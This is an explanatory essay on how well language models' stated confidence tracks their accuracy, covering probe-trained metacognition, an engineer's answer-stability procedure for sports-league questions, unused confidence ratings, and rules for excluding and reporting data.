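Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what a model learns when researchers train it to predict its own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of multiple-choice questions, two on academic subjects, one on medicine and two on arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might be trained on surgery and pharmacology and then tested on ophthalmology.

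For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model assigned to the right option and called this the model's accuracy. They then trained a copy of the model, with a probe at its last layer, to predict that probability before any answer was given. The confidence score therefore came from a probe, as in Kadavath and colleagues' work, and the trained copy could no longer answer questions itself.

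They also measured how strongly the original model favoured one option, whether right or wrong:

Consistency = 1 − H / log *M*, where H = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

*M* is the number of options and *p*ⱼ is the probability of option *j*. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

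Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation for the probe was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a written number.

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

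Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic result depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training included harder multiplications and easy additions. They therefore tested every trained model on all five sets. The last column below is the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, so a negative value means confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

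| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 |

The same pattern appeared in individual questions. The less similar a test question was to the nearest 100 training questions, the more confidence tended to move away from accuracy and towards consistency. The correlation between this shift and the question's distance from those training questions was 0.49.

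Early in training, the models' stated confidence followed the consistency of their answers on both training and held-out questions in academic subjects and medicine. With more training, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on held-out topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, as an outside observer could, without getting better at detecting their errors on other questions.

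Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the model instead of at the last layer, where the model is about to choose an option. Confidence still followed consistency on academic subjects and medicine, so that link was not just a by-product of reading the last layer. The closer link between confidence and accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

Confidence that follows consistency is still useful when a model knows a subject well, because the answer it strongly favours is then usually right, so confidence on the medical questions could correlate with accuracy at 0.81. Consistency becomes a worse guide as the model gets more questions wrong by repeatedly choosing the same false answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

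This limit may not apply to all training methods. The models in this study answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, whereas Damani and colleagues trained a model to analyse its uncertainty in words. But that analysis accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When they told the trained model to skip it, average ECE on the six unrelated tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

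None of these experiments tested events after a training cutoff, but the results of Yax and colleagues suggest what to expect. A model with data up to 2024, asked for the score of the 2026 World Cup final, might divide its probability among 1-0, 2-1 and 2-0, so confidence that follows consistency would be low. The same model would probably answer Argentina every time if asked which country holds the World Cup, so its confidence would be high even if that answer were out of date. A developer could train the model to report low confidence in outdated answers like this one, but it might learn to doubt only facts similar to the training examples.

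## Why confidence ratings may be collected and then left out of the analysis

Confidence ratings on a mix of famous, obscure and post-cutoff facts could show whether a model's stated confidence falls when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a sports-league test that requested such a rating with each of 320 closed-book questions. The engineer who ran the test "did not use these results" and gave no reason.

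### Playing time, with search on

The engineer had already formed a view of stated confidence from 320 other questions, which the models answered with web search on. Each asked for a league's total playing time, in hours, in the season that ended in 2023, including play-offs but not overtime. No website readily gives this total, so a model had to find the number of games and multiply it by the length of a game.

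The engineer worked out the right answers by hand and dropped two of the ten leagues after failing to verify their figures. Each of the four models answered five times per league, in separate chats, and the engineer then repeated the whole test. The models' memory feature was off because it had made the answers artificially alike in an early attempt.

Averaging each set of five answers gave 64 data points (eight leagues, four models and two runs). The engineer scored each answer by how close it came:

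Accuracy = 1 − |answer − true value| / true value

Average confidence and average accuracy had an R² of 0.02 across the 64 points, and the engineer concluded that they were uncorrelated.

Confidence ratings can be useful even when R² is low, especially if accuracy barely varies, and 93% of the individual answers had accuracy scores above 90%. Confidence and accuracy may also have measured different things. In an earlier post, *A Risk-Informed Framework for AI Use in Critical Applications*, the engineer defined confidence as the probability of being correct. A total that is 2% too high is incorrect by that definition but gets an accuracy score of 98%, so partial credit could make a well-calibrated model look underconfident.

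Stated confidence failed in one important case, where Gemini 3 Flash gave 90% confidence to a playing time for the Finnish women's basketball league that was almost 30% wrong. The engineer said this was the lowest confidence among the replies shown for that league, so the rating may have correctly signalled a less reliable answer, but few users would take 90% as a warning.

### Checking whether the answers agree

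The engineer then measured how much each set of five answers varied:

Stability = 1 − standard deviation / mean

Stability and accuracy had an R² of 0.94 across the same 64 points. The five points furthest from the trend came from the Finnish women's league and a Swedish hockey league. In some of these cases, the model overestimated the number of games every time, so its answers were consistent but wrong.

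The engineer used the closed-book questions to catch such cases. If a model declined to give a final's score with search off, the engineer took this as a sign that its training didn't cover the league, and removed the matching playing-time result. This left 52 points, with an R² of 0.995. The resulting procedure has two steps:

1. Turn search off and ask a few simple questions about the topic. If the model declines to answer, don't use it for that topic.
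2. If it answers, turn search on and ask the harder question five times in separate chats. The more the answers agree, the more they deserve trust.

Part of this very close fit comes from the arithmetic. The table below uses an assumed true playing time of 500 hours and the sample standard deviation.

| Five answers, in hours | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 every time | 100% | 100% |
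| 500 four times, 425 once | 97% | 93% |
| 500 four times, 350 once | 94% | 86% |
| 350 every time | 70% | 100% |

Doubling the size of a single mistake roughly doubles the loss on both scores. Sets with one wrong answer therefore fall close to a straight line, whatever the subject. Sets where the model repeats the same mistake fall far from that line, and the filter removed some of them.

The filter did not use the accuracy of the playing-time answers, which makes the result more credible. A line fitted to the first half of the data also predicted average accuracy in the second half to within 3.6 percentage points. But the second half covered the same eight leagues, and half of its data came from models already in the first half, so this is weak evidence about other subjects.

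The two headline R² values also cover different data, with the 0.02 for confidence based on all 64 points and the 0.995 for stability based on the filtered 52. On all 64 points, the R² for stability was still far higher than for confidence, at 0.94, but the engineer did not report the R² for confidence on the filtered 52.

### Possible reasons for leaving the ratings out

The engineer's reasons are a matter of inference, but the posts contain some clues.

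The result with search on probably convinced the engineer that the model's stated confidence was unreliable. The engineer introduced the next measure with the words "Since model self-confidence is not reliable" and, commenting on the forum as Jadair, called self-reported confidence "very poorly correlated with the actual accuracy".

However, the models answered those questions using a search engine. Their confidence ratings therefore concern the pages they found and the calculations they made, whereas ratings given without search concern whether the model remembers the fact. A model could be bad at judging its calculations but good at recognising that it doesn't remember a fact. GPT-5, for example, reported knowing essentially none of the financial facts from after its measured knowledge boundary.

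Jadair also mentioned seeing Gemini give "confident guesses" on questions outside its training period. This may refer only to the tone of the replies. If it refers to the unused ratings, it is a finding about the questions the post leaves open.

Another likely reason is that the procedure didn't need the ratings. The engineer remarked that the filter checked only whether the model had given a closed-book answer, not whether the answer was right. This would explain the omission, but it is also a weakness in the filter.

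Gemini gave a score for every league in every season within its training period, including the Finnish women's league, where all its scores were wrong. The filter can't have counted refusals about later seasons, because ChatGPT-5-mini declined all of those questions. Counting them would have removed 16 points, and the filter removed only 12. The filter therefore can't have removed any of Gemini's results. If a model always guesses, researchers can't use refusals to detect what it doesn't know, but a low confidence rating could still indicate it.

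Refusals may also have left too few answers to analyze. Judging by the published percentages, Gemini answered about 11 questions on events after the training cutoff, Grok five, Opus two and ChatGPT-5-mini none. Excluding the three answers that Grok found by searching leaves about 15, of which only one is right. One right answer is too few for any analysis to show that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. But this doesn't explain why the engineer left out the ratings for earlier seasons, for which Gemini alone gave about 64 answers.

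The ratings may have been so high that they barely varied, a ceiling effect common in small models. Cacioli's formal check classed his untrained Gemma model's near-maximum ratings as invalid, but he still reported their AUROC as a baseline for judging whether training had helped. If the sports ratings were also near 100%, that would be worth reporting, because users would have no warning when a model hadn't learned a score.

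Finally, the engineer may have thought the sample too small. The 2025 season supplied only eight distinct questions, one per league. Four models answered each question twice, which makes 64 attempts, but attempts at the same question are not independent. Statisticians often approximate the effective sample size as:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number per league, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same league. With n = 64, m = 8 and ρ = 0.5, the 64 attempts give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and if ρ is 1, only as much as eight. This small effective sample is a good reason to treat the results with caution, but it applies equally to the stability results, which come from the same eight leagues.

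The first two explanations together seem the most plausible. The engineer had already decided that stated confidence was unreliable, and then found a filter that worked without it.

### Close guesses and partial credit

The engineer scored closed-book answers with the same accuracy formula, which gives partial credit for being close. Suppose the winning team in a basketball final scored 90 points. A model that has no record of the game but knows what basketball scores look like might guess 80:

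1 − |80 − 90| / 90 = 0.89

An accuracy of 89% looks like slightly imperfect knowledge, but the model knew nothing about this game.

The credit also depends on the sport. In ice hockey, a guess of three goals gets 75% if the true number is four. If the true number is three, a guess of four gets 67% and a guess of seven gets −33%. A difference in average accuracy between a basketball league and a hockey league may therefore reflect the size of typical scores more than what the model has learned.

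Partial credit is more reasonable for playing time, because an estimate within 1% may be good enough for the user. The confidence request should then state the tolerance, for example by asking how likely the answer is to be within 1% of the true value. For the score of a final, an exact match is the better test of memory.

### What the unused ratings could have shown

The ratings could have shown whether Gemini was less confident about the 2025 finals than about earlier ones. Even 11 answers could have revealed severe overconfidence. If one of the 11 was right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from near 0 to about 41%, so an average confidence of 70% would have been clearly too high. The true interval is somewhat wider because the answers came from two runs over the same eight leagues.

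Questions about the Finnish women's league test knowledge of obscure facts. In each of two runs, Gemini gave wrong answers for four seasons within its training period, for a total of eight. If its confidence in those answers averaged 30%, compared with 95% for answers about the American National Football League (NFL), the ratings would have been a useful warning. If both averaged 95%, neither Gemini's refusals nor its ratings would have revealed the gap.

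An analysis of the 320 ratings could go as follows:

1. Count an answer as right only if it matches the winning score exactly. Decide in advance what to do with answers about the wrong season. ChatGPT-5-mini often gave the next year's NFL final, with the correct date for that game, and the engineer mostly accepted these answers.
2. Separate answers from refusals, and leave out the three questions that Grok answered by searching. Report how many refusals came with a rating, but don't treat these ratings as confidence in a score. Şenol and colleagues also left ratings on abstentions out of calibration in EHQ-3000.
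3. To test for a warning, compare each model's average confidence on the 2025 finals with its average on earlier finals in the same leagues.
4. To test discrimination, compare right answers with wrong ones from the same model and the same season.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by league, not by reply.

The comparison in step 4 needs a version of AUROC that counts pairs only within each combination of model and season, *s*:

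AUROC within seasons = Σₛ (Hₛ + ½Tₛ) / Σₛ (Rₛ × Wₛ)

Rₛ and Wₛ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Hₛ is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and Tₛ is the number of ties. If pairs included answers from different seasons, the drop in confidence from step 3 would affect the score.

This version could still be high because the model is more confident about famous leagues than obscure ones. That would help someone choose which leagues to ask about, but it wouldn't show that, within a league, the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. With so few answers per league, the data could give only a rough estimate of that difference.

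For step 5, a researcher can draw eight leagues at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result using every reply from the chosen leagues. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on which leagues happened to be in the test. Because eight is a small number for this method, it would also help to recalculate the result with each league left out in turn. If the result disappears without the Finnish women's league, it describes that league rather than all eight.

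### A rule for unreadable ratings

Some researchers state which ratings they exclude. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with five versions of each prompt. They asked for a confidence figure between 0 and 1 after each answer and used software to read it from the reply. They included the ratings for a combination of model, question set and prompt only if the software could read at least 80% of them.

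Researchers may leave out all the confidence ratings when only some can be read as numbers, because those may not be typical of the rest. A model might write a number when it is sure and a sentence when it isn't, so analyzing only the numbers would make it look more confident than it was.

The 80% rule limits this error. If a share *m* of the ratings is missing and the rest average *c*, the average of all the ratings lies between (1 − *m*)*c* and (1 − *m*)*c* + *m*. If the available ratings average 90%, the full average is between 72% and 92% when 20% are missing, and between 18% and 98% when 80% are missing.

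The 80% rule mattered most for Mistral 7B. With one version of the prompt, the software could read only 0.2% of its ratings on film reviews and 0.6% on news articles. With the other three versions that Karmakar and Chatterjee compared, Mistral passed the threshold in 12 of 15 cases. Averaging all of Mistral's results would have hidden this failure. The models had only eight tokens for the rating, so Mistral may sometimes have started a sentence and run out of tokens before reaching the number.

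Karmakar and Chatterjee also checked whether their choice of an 80% threshold affected their conclusions. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the five main models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Changing the threshold to 70% or 90% moved each model's average by at most two points.

The wording of the confidence request made a bigger difference for Llama 3.2 3B. Its overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32 when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. But only one version of the prompt passed the threshold, down from three, so the two averages cover different prompts. Readers can see this because the researchers published how many prompts each average covered.

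They also reported an error in their own software, which had marked many step-by-step answers to school science questions as wrong because it looked for the chosen letter in the wrong place. The models' accuracy appeared to be 10% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept the full replies, so they could score them again with a different rule, which gave 47% to 71%.

### Ratings as a screening tool

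Researchers can also use a model's confidence to choose the questions for a study. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics helps a model judge claims it knows little about. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, whose training cutoff is October 2023.

For each of 20 news topics, the researchers asked the model when the event took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, what facts it could recall and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. They kept the eight topics for which the model reported no reliable knowledge, recalled no specific facts and gave a confidence of 1. They excluded the other twelve, for which it reported reliable knowledge and a confidence of 4.

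They then had the model judge 800 machine-written false claims about the eight topics and give its basis for each judgement. It reported no reliable basis for 398 claims, where its confidence averaged 2.3, and general knowledge for 370, where its confidence averaged 4.4. The main experiment used a sample of 240 false claims and 40 true ones.

The model's reports did predict how well it judged the claims. Without a briefing, it rated the true claims 1.27 points more believable on a seven-point scale than the false ones for which it had reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points more believable than the false ones for which it had reported no basis. This doesn't prove that it lacked information about the events, because some false claims are easier to reject on general grounds. For instance, the model could reject a claim about implanted microchips at the World Economic Forum without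 knowing anything about the 2024 meeting.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the screening relies on the model's own reports and not on its training data. Some of the choices look odd. The screening kept "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases" because the model reported no reliable knowledge of it, but excluded "US Cost of Living" because the model reported reliable knowledge of that topic. The training data certainly contained a great deal about both. The wording of a topic may have affected the model's answer as much as the topic's date did.

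This kind of screening suits a study of persuasion better than a study of stated confidence. A researcher who keeps only questions with a confidence of 1 can't test whether higher confidence goes with better answers, because the ratings no longer vary. The screening would also remove any question on which the model was confidently wrong. The 80% rule in the reliability audit avoids this problem because it depends on whether the ratings are readable, not on how high they are.

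### How selective reporting misleads

Leaving out a measure is harmful when the decision depends on the result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed this with simulated experiments in which no real effect existed. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests one measure will find a false effect 5% of the time. If the researcher collects two related measures, tests each one and their average, and reports whichever gives an effect, the rate rises to 9.5%. It rose to 60.7% when this was combined with three other common practices, including adding participants after looking at the result and dropping one of three experimental conditions.

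They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, some of whom listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four". By choosing freely among analyses, they obtained the statistically significant result that the song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger.

Researchers may leave confidence ratings out of an analysis without intending to deceive anyone. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, recall that they and many colleagues had dropped measures, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. People thought this was wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

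Leaving collected measures out of a report appears to be common. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2016), in *Underreporting in Psychology Experiments*, compared published psychology experiments with their original questionnaires, which an institutional rule had made public. In about 70% of the studies, researchers did not report all the outcomes they had measured, and in about 40% they did not fully report the experimental conditions. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant.

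The same selection could distort the evidence on stated confidence. Suppose many researchers each test a model on 40 questions, the model gets four right in each test, and its ratings are unrelated to whether it is right. The true AUROC is 0.5, but chance will produce values above 0.6 in about a quarter of the tests. If only the researchers who get those values publish, the average published AUROC will be about 0.69, so useless ratings will look moderately informative.

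A researcher who wants to promote repeated-answer agreement might also make stated confidence look worse by reporting it only on questions where it predicts correctness poorly. The engineer's unused ratings could have supported the post's conclusion or weakened it, and nothing suggests that the engineer looked at the results and then hid them.

### Justified exclusion and undisclosed omission

Simmons and colleagues propose that researchers list every variable they collected and, if they remove observations, also report the results with them included. The engineer did fairly well by these standards. In the post, the engineer states that the ratings exist but aren't used in the analysis, and gives the R² for stability both before the filter (0.94) and after it (0.995). A change log records that the engineer later dropped an extra check based on Google result counts.

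The post doesn't include a reason for leaving the ratings out or a summary of them. It also doesn't specify which refusals led the engineer to remove a point. The filter removed 12 points, but only six of the 64 combinations of league, model and run had no closed-book scores at all. The engineer may have removed a point whenever the model declined to answer the question about the 2023 season, since the playing-time question was about that season.

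Whether an exclusion is justified depends on the reason for it, and each reason calls for a different disclosure.

| Reason for leaving ratings out | Is it a good reason? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The reply contains no readable number | Yes, but the remaining ratings may be unrepresentative | The share of readable ratings for each model and prompt, and the minimum share for inclusion |
| The model declined to answer | Yes, for calibration and discrimination | The number of refusals, and any ratings attached to them |
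| The model searched the web despite an instruction not to | Yes, for a closed-book test | The number of such replies, and the results with and without them |
| Almost all the ratings are near 100% | No, because this shows that the model gives little warning | The spread of the ratings, and accuracy at the highest ones |
| Another measure predicts accuracy better | No, because readers need the comparison | Both measures, calculated on the same answers |
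| The sample is too small | Only for claims that need a larger sample | The counts, a simple summary and the uncertainty |
| The investigator had no time to analyse them | Yes, if the investigator says so | The number of ratings, the reason and the raw data |

Researchers should ideally set the rule for leaving out ratings before they see which answers were right. If they see the need for a rule only later, as Cacioli did when he abandoned his planned selection of training questions, they can report the original analysis next to the new one and label the new one exploratory.

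A good exclusion rule can be short. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with human volunteers and removed nine of the 758 people who submitted the survey, including people who had rushed, given the same rating throughout or used a leaked link. They registered the main tests in advance and reported that the briefing had not significantly improved people's average judgement, although they had hoped it would.

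A table with 320 rows would be enough for the sports leagues. Each row would give the model, league, season, run, full reply, winning score and stated confidence, and would note whether the model declined to answer or searched. Anyone could then check whether Gemini's confidence fell for the 2025 finals or for the Finnish women's league.
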